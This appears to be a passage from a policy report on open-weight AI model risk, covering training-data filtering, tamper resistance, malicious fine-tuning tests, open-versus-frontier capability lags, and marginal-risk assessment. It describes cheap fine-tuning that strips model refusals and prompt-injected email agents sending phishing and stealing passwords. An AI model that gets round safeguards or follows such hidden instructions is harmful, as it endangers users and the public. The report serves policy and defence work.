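Their filter began with a list of terms related to dangerous biology. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was about 8 percent of documents in the main stage of training and 9 percent in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small AI classifier read the flagged documents from the final stage and kept the harmless ones, which cut the share removed there to about 5 percent. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

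The researchers tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

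The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights) and 305 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles restored none of the knowledge, though it quickly defeated the rival defences. Filtering would therefore protect the hospital from an accident that refusals would not prevent.

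An attack of ten thousand steps is still cheap. O'Brien and colleagues' four attacks together took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, or less than 10 chip-hours each. One attack costs about $50 if the attacker already has suitable text, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026).

That text may be a bigger obstacle than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues used a collection of biology papers that, with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to make, about 4,000 times the price of the computing. A collection of truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, because the work takes experts. Most lone attackers could not afford to make one, though a state could. But a dataset can be copied as easily as a model, so this protection would weaken greatly once somebody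 published such a collection.

### When the missing data is public

Maiwald and colleagues studied a case in which attackers can already get the data. Protein language models learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, and removed all viral proteins from the training data for some of them. This filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their other results, and the effect grew with model size.

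Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 for the largest model. By the rule of thumb for training compute, that model took about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations to train, while the reversal took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹, less than 0.5 percent as many. The cost of reversal rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. The researchers caution that skill at predicting viral proteins, which they measured, is not the same as the ability to cause harm.

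Training the 3-billion-weight model also took about 1/17,000 of the 10²⁶ operations that SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act set as their threshold. A federal law that used the same threshold would not cover specialised biological models, even though their developers usually publish the weights.

### How far filtering could go

Better filters may make the method much stronger. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The effect again grew with model size, but their largest model had 1.8 billion weights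 and Kimi K3 has over 1,500 times as many, so applying the result to Kimi K3 would be a large extrapolation.

Filtering out only part of the biology training data seems to do little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused the filters from an older model and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without those cuts. The two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cuts. But the result is what one would expect if the remaining half still contained most of the important facts.

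The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that filtering is more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because the precise facts a model needs to help with a biological weapon appear in relatively few documents, whereas it can pick up a habit such as being abusive from almost anywhere.

A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues' models answered dangerous-biology questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. The added risk is limited because a person who can find the right passage could often just read it. Casper and colleagues point out that experts search better than novices, but they know of no test of whether large models search worse when they lack knowledge of the subject. In O'Brien and colleagues' study, circuit breaking,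 a defence that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, helped against supplied passages, but no defence survived an attack that combined passages with fine-tuning.

The biggest gap is in cybersecurity. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking. A programmer needs much the same knowledge to fix a flaw as to exploit it, so a developer that removed this knowledge would probably produce a poor coding model that few customers wanted. Anthropic's finding that general reasoning helps with hacking also suggests that filtering would have limited effect. The best-supported durable safeguard therefore applies to biology, while the federal review set up in 2026 selects models on cyber capability alone.

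A newer method might reduce the commercial cost. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a model so that a sensitive ability collects in a separate part, which the developer can then remove. In models of up to 5 billion weights, the results came close to those of filtering. A developer could publish the model without that part and offer the complete version to vetted customers on its own servers, but it would still have to protect the complete version from theft.

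### Training a model to resist changes

Other researchers try to remove a dangerous ability after training so that it is hard to restore. Casper and colleagues report that developers of these defences often claim their methods withstand thousands of harmful fine-tuning examples, but that outside testers have consistently broken even the best ones within several hundred fine-tuning steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

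O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their filtered models false information about the subjects that had been filtered out. This did not help much, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous-biology questions. They suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

It is also hard to know which defences work. *TamperBench* (2026) says that researchers use different attacks and different measures of success, so their results can't be compared. It offers a common set of nine attacks and applies them to 21 open-weight models. Casper and colleagues welcome such toolkits but think none yet covers the full range of attacks. People also merge, compress and prune models, but researchers have mostly tested defences against fine-tuning alone.

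Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved problems. The most important one for lawmakers is whether any defence can make tampering expensive enough to matter, since even thousands of steps of tampering may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for better methods of removing abilities. Developers could not comply with a law that required tamper-resistant training today, because nobody knows how to do it.

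Developers could do more with existing methods. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025. The documentation for six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, none mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only gpt-oss came with tests of what happens when someone tampers with the model. The other developers may have done such work without reporting it.

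### Testing the worst case before release

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show how a developer can estimate what attackers will do with a published model. Wallace and colleagues took the role of an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They trained one version for dangerous biology, with a web browser and material from experts, and another on 264 hacking exercises.

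The altered model's biology scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing, but it still scored below OpenAI's hosted o3 model on all but one of the company's own biology tests. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528. Hacking ability hardly changed, and neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that the altered model did not reach its "High" level of danger in either field. For biology, a model reaches that level if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

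This kind of test is much more informative than a refusal rate because it measures the model an attacker would have. The study by Wallace and colleagues has several limits, most of which they acknowledge. Their datasets were small and contained no newly discovered flaws in real software. They did not train the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added.

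The result of a worst-case test can also become outdated after release. People find better ways to train a model and better software to run it as an agent, and both can raise its abilities without any action by the developer. A test today therefore estimates what attackers can do now, and may underestimate what they can do in a year.

Wallace and colleagues warn against comparing each release only with existing open-weight models. Each release could be a small step, but a series of them could together reach a dangerous level. A developer should therefore also have a fixed limit that doesn't depend on what its rivals have published.

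### Whether a federal standard could require such tests

A federal standard could reasonably require worst-case testing from developers near the frontier. OpenAI has shown that such testing is possible, and a budget of a few million dollars is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. A university couldn't afford that, so the rule should exempt models that are clearly weaker than those already available. The FRONTIER Act would already require a developer to publish a new report when it releases the weights of a hosted model, and Congress could require that report to include a worst-case test.

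No accepted method exists for testing how well safeguards resist attack. If a statute fixed one, developers could train their models to pass it, and Casper and colleagues warn that weak tests encourage superficial safeguards. A better statute would require the test, set the attacker's minimum budget, and let an agency update the methods. An independent evaluator should run part of the test, since a developer that wants to publish a model has little reason to attack it as hard as possible.

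Evaluators also need enough time before the weights are published. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American testers released their findings on 23 July, so governments can learn something useful in that time. But they ran only a limited set of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and eleven days is probably too short for them to seriously attempt malicious training. A standard would have to give evaluators the weights earlier or require a longer wait before publication.

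### Why removable safeguards are still worth having

Requiring models to refuse harmful requests can still prevent some misuse, even if determined attackers can remove the refusals for a few dollars. Many people who ask a model for something harmful are impulsive or lazy, and some of them will give up when it refuses.

Suppose a published model would cause 100 units of harm, 60 from casual misusers and 40 from determined ones. If refusals stop half of the casual harm and none of the rest, they avert 30 units, which is a large benefit for a measure that takes little effort. For biological weapons, the casual share might be only 5 units, and the same refusals would avert 2.5. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the value of a removable safeguard depends heavily on the type of harm. Refusals are worth requiring against harassment and simple fraud, but officials should give them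 almost no weight when deciding whether a model that could help start an epidemic is safe to publish.

Safeguards also become less useful over time, because a casual misuser may come across a version of the model that somebody else has modified. Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The decline should be slower for very large models. Few individuals can run Kimi K3 at home, so most will use it through a company that hosts it, and that company can keep the original refusals and add its own filters.

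Some removable safeguards protect the user, who has no reason to remove them. An AI agent that reads email can come across a message in which a criminal has hidden instructions for it. NIST found that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow such instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known attack of this kind that CAISI tried. Better resistance to hijacking helps honest businesses that download the model, even though a criminal could remove it from a private copy.

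### What a law could demand of an open developer

A law can't usefully require a developer to monitor misuse of downloaded copies or to guarantee that those copies will keep refusing harmful requests. Such a requirement would amount to a ban on publishing weights, as would requiring a kill switch that works on downloaded copies. Watermarks that would let investigators identify a model are also unreliable, because Casper and colleagues report that common changes such as compression and fine-tuning can make them undetectable.

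The duties whose effects last after release are mostly those a developer completes beforehand, and the clearest example is filtering training data. If a developer leaves out dangerous biology, every copy of the model starts without it, and even a year later an attacker has to find the material and teach it to the model. Inspectors would need to see what the developer removed, since the model documentation that Casper and colleagues read often omits how much data was filtered. Proving cryptographically that a large model was trained in a particular way still takes far too much computation, so for now inspectors would have to examine records and run their own tests.

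A law could also require a wider margin of safety for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues argue that the warning levels that trigger extra precautions should be lower for these models because developers can't add protection after release. A leading Chinese developer helped write this framework, which is encouraging, but GLM-5.2's record on exploit tasks shows that a written framework is only a start. Özcan and colleagues describe a similar approach in the EU's code of practice, which encourages open-weight developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model.

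Some duties can continue after publication because they concern the developer's own conduct. Regulation could require the developer to keep its training records, repeat the worst-case test after a year with the best methods then available, and report the results to the government and to companies that host the model. If the result were bad, defenders would know what to prepare for and officials would have a reason to delay the developer's next release, although existing copies could not be recalled.

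The most durable rule for biology might restrict data instead of models. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering training data is not enough by itself, and that controlling access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them may be necessary. Public viral sequences are as hard to recall as published weights, so a data rule would mainly help with dangerous data that scientists have yet to produce. Such a rule need not hold back much other research. When the researchers removed only some viral families from the training data, the models generally did worse on those families and about as well as before on the rest.

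## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Safety requirements for hosted models can keep a capability out of general circulation only until someone publishes an open-weight model that has it. Estimates from 2026 of this lag, counted from when the capability first appears in a hosted frontier model, range from about six weeks to ten months. Much of the disagreement comes from how people measure it.

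### How to count a lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to find the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open-weight model and count the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, using an index that puts older and newer models on one scale. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score.

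By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on the index, so the lag had grown to 93 days. A lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so estimates made on a release day are the lowest. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

These backward-looking lags measure how long ago closed models were as good as today's best open-weight model. A legislator more often needs the forward-looking lag, which is how long open-weight models will take to match today's best hosted model. Nobody can measure that until it happens. In July, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put Kimi K3 about five months behind on an index by the research group Epoch AI. It also forecast that Chinese developers would need 8.6 to 11 months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released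 to selected partners in April. Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance, and a backward-looking lag doesn't reflect such an advance until an open-weight model matches it.

The forecast may have slightly overestimated the lag. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5, which scaling01 rates almost level with Mythos Preview. If these ratings are right, an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview's general ability about seven months after Mythos Preview was released. That would not mean it also matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

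### Government tests of hacking

The most careful public study of lag in cyber capability is AISI's, published in July 2026. It used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as reverse engineering or breaking into a website. The easiest suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest usually take someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

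AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even at release.

AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. It treats its network simulation result as weaker evidence because it has fewer network simulations than narrow tasks. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber capability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which supports the lower figure.

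*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security company Irregular, found the same contrast between short and long tasks. It reports that GLM-5.2 had technical skill comparable to GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on bounded problems but solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios, often stalling after an early success. A skilled criminal who can connect the stages themselves may therefore get help only about four months behind the frontier, while someone who needs the model to run the whole attack would have to wait longer.

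Open-weight models are also cheaper. At list prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though repetition helps only with steps that the model sometimes completes.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the larger Kimi K3 later in July. In the test on 41 Chrome flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control, whereas the leading American models did so on an average of 20 flaws. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times.

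The gap between step 17 and step 28.5 is larger than it looks, because the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out. But the single completion means that anyone with the hardware can now download a model that sometimes takes over a small, poorly defended network by itself, once it has a way in.

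Newer open-weight models are better at this work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts their lag in cyber capability at 6 to 7 months as of October 2026, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. If Epoch counted back from the model's August announcement, GLM-5.3 matched the frontier models of January or February, which predate Mythos Preview.

IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* ("Moonshot opens the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro, which tops Agent Arena's open-source ranking") reports Moonshot's own results for the model. It scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, the Chrome test, compared with the 32 percent that the government testers measured for Kimi K3. The two setups may differ, but an improvement that large is probably real. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 on the same test, so the test can no longer show how far ahead the best hosted models are.

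### One model, several lags

General capability is harder to measure because someone has to decide how much each skill counts. An evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI combined them with a method that psychologists developed for exams, in which a harder question counts as stronger evidence of ability:

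chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(d − a))

Here a is the model's ability and d is the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures across many models, then finds when American models reached the same ability. V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale, and GPT-5.5, released at almost the same time, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about 8 months behind.

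By contrast, *How far behind is open-source AI?* by yaroslavvb puts the same model 2.2 months behind on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. Other models also have more than one estimated lag.

| Open-weight model | Measured on | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests that DeepSeek chose | About 2 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 | yaroslavvb |
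| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 5 | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network attack | More than 7 | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 4 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's general benchmarks | About 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 | AISI |
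| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.5 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | About 3 | Raschka |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the spread comes from what each test covers. According to scaling01, tasks for agents and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and Chinese developers are strong at both. Results also differ between cybersecurity tests, so a regulator who looked at only one could wrongly conclude that the lag had vanished. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding vulnerabilities, slightly more than Anthropic's Mythos 5, but 54.4 percent on building exploits, where Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent.

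The scoring rule can affect the measured gap as much as the tasks do. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) rescored a benchmark of security work that includes writing rules to detect attacks. On one part, the median open-weight model scored 0.63 and the median closed model 0.43 under the original scoring. Under the new scoring, the open-weight median was still 0.63, but the closed median was 0.70.

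Developers also fit their models to public tests, sometimes by accident, because the questions and similar tasks end up in the training data. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models* finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. DeepSeek's results fit this pattern, with V4 Pro only two months behind on the benchmarks the company selected. CAISI used a list of benchmarks it had committed to in advance, including tests that DeepSeek could not have seen.

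Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to benchmarks too. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but some independent evidence suggests the same about the next version. IT之家 reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but only thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which rates models by how well they serve real users.

Private tests can err in the other direction and overstate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup there lowers the models' scores. This probably does not explain CAISI's 8-month figure, because CAISI ran V4 Pro itself and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a public science test. The private-test figure therefore deserves more weight than the public one, though several of the tests behind it are not fully private.

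A model's score also depends on how hard testers try to draw out its ability. GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5 to 10 percent when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics. AISI made no special effort to draw out ability and thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models. An attacker with months to work on one model would find better settings than a tester with a week. Moonshot, by contrast, published Kimi K3's scores at maximum effort. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi says this usually took many more tokens than similar tests of its American rivals, and estimates that the model was really about six months behind.

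Estimates of the lag also differ because they use different release dates. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, eleven days before it published the weights, so the model's lag was 53 days measured to the announcement and 64 measured to the publication of the weights. The later date is the right one for misuse that depends on removing safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, so that model's announcement date would be a poor choice for the same reason.

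A laboratory can use a closed model long before anyone outside sees it. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview, or an earlier version of it, from 24 February, six weeks before its release to partners. Every public estimate of the lag leaves out stronger models that the leading laboratories have not released. Open-weight models therefore trail those laboratories' internal models by longer than any figure in the table, though outsiders can't measure how much longer.

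Estimates of the lag also carry statistical error. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, a score of 151.6 on its general index, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3. The central score puts the model about five months behind. At the bottom of the range it would be over eight months behind, and at the top it would be level with nearly every closed model of the time. The range somewhat overstates the uncertainty about the lag, because errors in the index may push all the models' scores in the same direction. Still, a one-month change between two estimates is probably too small to matter to a lawmaker.

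### Whether the lag is shrinking

AISI's figures suggest that the lag is shrinking, and so does yaroslavvb's chart, in which it peaked at nearly 10 months in December 2024. But *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, and has grown since. Epoch AI's average lag for general capability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

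Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They argue that a leading laboratory pulls ahead with a new method, such as training models to reason, and that the others then copy it and close the gap. In their data, open-weight models matched the first closed model of each new era in half the time it took in the previous era. However, the data cover only three eras, which allows just two comparisons. The frontier also keeps moving while the others catch up with an era's first model, so the finding is compatible with a lag that stays at several months.

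AISI's shorter lag may partly reflect the timing of its tests. GLM-5.2 matched models from before the large cyber advances of April 2026, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those advances. Epoch's later figure of 6 to 7 months comes from a different set of tests, but it does not suggest that the lag in cyber kept shrinking. The evidence supports planning for a lag of roughly four to eight months in cyber, without assuming that the lag will stay in that range or soon disappear.

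Even if the lag stays constant, the difference in ability can grow. According to scaling01, the length of software tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a model four months behind can complete tasks half as long as the frontier model can, and a model eight months behind can complete tasks a quarter as long. If progress speeds up, the same number of months covers a larger difference, which is what thezvi means by "the months are denser now."

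### What a regulator can learn from the lag

The lag limits how long a control on hosted models alone can hold back a capability. Suppose criminals would use a new capability to do 10 units of harm a month, and a control stopped all of it until an open-weight equivalent appeared. The control would avert 40 units if the lag was four months and 80 if it was eight. If officials took two months to impose it, those figures would fall to 20 and 60. The same delay therefore removes a larger share of the benefit when the lag is short.

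This is an upper limit because stolen weights or resold access could spread the capability sooner. The limit also applies only to people who can run the open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is as large as Kimi K3, so most individuals could not run it at home. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the frontier within a year. A control might therefore delay a lone amateur longer than a company or a state, unless the amateur rents the hardware.

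A regulator should use the forward-looking lag for the particular capability it wants to control. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would last up to 90 days before it needed renewal, about as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on Raschka's general index. But open-weight models might take much longer to catch up on advanced exploits, so an order concerning those could expire well before a substitute arrived.

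The lag also doesn't directly measure harm, since a model can be far behind the frontier and still be dangerous. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, which lags by 6 to 7 months, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. How much damage they would do depends on how quickly users get the update and how many criminals try, which can't be learned by comparing release dates.

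The lag also doesn't measure the difference between the tools criminals can use, because the UK and US testers switched off the hosted models' filters to see their full ability. Someone using the public version has to get past those filters, whereas someone who downloads Kimi K3 can remove its refusals. For a criminal whom the filters stop, an open-weight model several months behind may already be the more capable tool.

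### Why the cyber lag does not apply to biology

AISI tested only cyber capability and says its results cannot be used to infer other abilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology. It measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so a model that readily gives wrong instructions would look dangerous on this test.

Moonshot's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro differ widely between the two fields. On BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, it scored 80.6, compared with 78.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 81.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. On ExploitBench, it was 25 points behind GPT-6 Astra. The biology scores are so close that the benchmark may no longer separate strong models, and a good score on it does not mean a model could help someone make a weapon.

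OpenAI's 2025 test of gpt-oss gives a rough but more direct estimate of the lag in dangerous capabilities. The retrained version roughly matched the hosted o3 in outside tests, though not in most of OpenAI's own, and o3 had come out less than four months before gpt-oss. But OpenAI built both models, so the result doesn't show how quickly an independent developer would catch up. A federal agency that wanted to base a biology rule on the lag would need to commission its own measurements, with private test questions and a retrained version of each open-weight model.

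## What open release adds, and whom a restriction delays

The harm from an open-weight model catching up with a hosted one depends on what people could already do without it, which varies widely. An intelligence agency may gain almost nothing from a published model that finds software flaws, because it has its own tools. A bored teenager or a hospital's two-person security team may gain a lot.

### Marginal risk in six steps

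Marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond existing substitutes, was the basis of NTIA's 2024 decision not to restrict open weights. The usual method of assessing it comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who count both closed models and older technologies, such as web search, among the substitutes. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

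1. Describe the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two threats and reached different conclusions. They rated the marginal risk of criminals using open-weight models to find software flaws as low. Attackers had long used automated tools for this, defenders could run the same tools first, and the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had used an open-weight model. They rated the marginal risk as considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. People could already make such images with photo editors, but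 a fine-tuned open-weight model lets someone with no skill produce them, sometimes on a phone. Victims had already been harmed, and good defences were hard to find.

They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. Those six did not show that open-weight models had increased the risk, though their conclusions may still be right. Claims that a release is safe should meet the same standard, since a lack of evidence for added risk does not show that there is none. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it was still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

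What open release adds also depends on the actual safeguards of the hosted model it is compared with, which can be weak. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers broke the safeguards of OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's fine-tuning service, using ten training examples and spending less than $0.20. But a provider can fix such a weakness once it learns of it, so a comparison made on release day understates what open release adds later.

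Even a complete assessment doesn't settle whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues note that their method leaves out the benefits of release, the downsides of withholding a model, and dangers nobody has thought of.

### The laboratory trial in biology

The best evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. They had eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. About half could use the internet but no AI. The rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

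Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69 percent versus 55 percent), though a difference of that size could be due to chance. They also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

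The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, but it can't rule out a smaller one that would still worry a biosecurity official. The researchers had planned for 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. So few finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The models' mistakes help explain the weak result. They often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one of the core tasks, and a novice can't easily spot such errors. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because videos show how to do the physical steps.

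This is indirect evidence about open weights, because the trial compared AI with the internet rather than an open-weight model with a hosted one. But the models had their classifiers turned off, which makes them closer to a downloaded model than to the public service. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

### What newer models have changed

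Open-weight models have since overtaken the hosted models of summer 2025, and the gains seem largest in work done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The earlier trial showed that success on such tasks may not carry over to the laboratory. Such success would matter more if attackers could hand the physical steps to a contractor or an automated laboratory.

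The American developer Reflection AI used marginal risk to decide on the release of Beam, its first open-weight model. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with 12 other open-weight models. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61 percent, the highest of the 13 models and just ahead of GLM-5.2 at 60.7 percent. The reference score for human experts was 31 percent. The company rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", its term for a model that adds nothing material beyond comparable open-weight models.

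Reflection AI also ran a small trial in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Half used an early version of Beam and half used Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 scored zero, and one person in the Kimi group scored 56.

The company concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but 20 people are too few to support that, especially without a group that used only the internet. The person who scored 56 deserves more attention than the average, because a biological attack needs only one capable attacker. Nobody tested that person's plan in a laboratory, so it may not have worked. The trial does give some support to the narrower claim that Beam adds little to what Kimi K3 already offers.

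### Cyber attacks

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of automatically finding software flaws as low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions look less safe now that individuals run attack campaigns that used to need a skilled team.

Epoch AI found that the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, which is a good case for testing the six steps. A criminal could study a fix to learn what was wrong, then attack people who have not installed it. Skilled attackers already do this by hand, and browser makers defend against it with automatic updates. The model makes these attacks faster and cheaper to develop, and no provider sees the requests. Browser makers could respond by getting fixes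 to users faster.

It is not known how many criminals who previously lacked the skill would now try this kind of attack. The model adds little to what a state's hackers can already do, but it might give a small gang a capability it could not have bought. The marginal risk for this kind of attack is therefore probably no longer low, though nobody has measured it.

Defenders and criminals send much the same requests, so a provider's filter will either stop some defenders or let some criminals through. The advantage of a hosted model over GLM-5.3 is therefore smaller here than it would be for biological weapons, where few honest users need the most dangerous answers.

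### Small steps and a growing total

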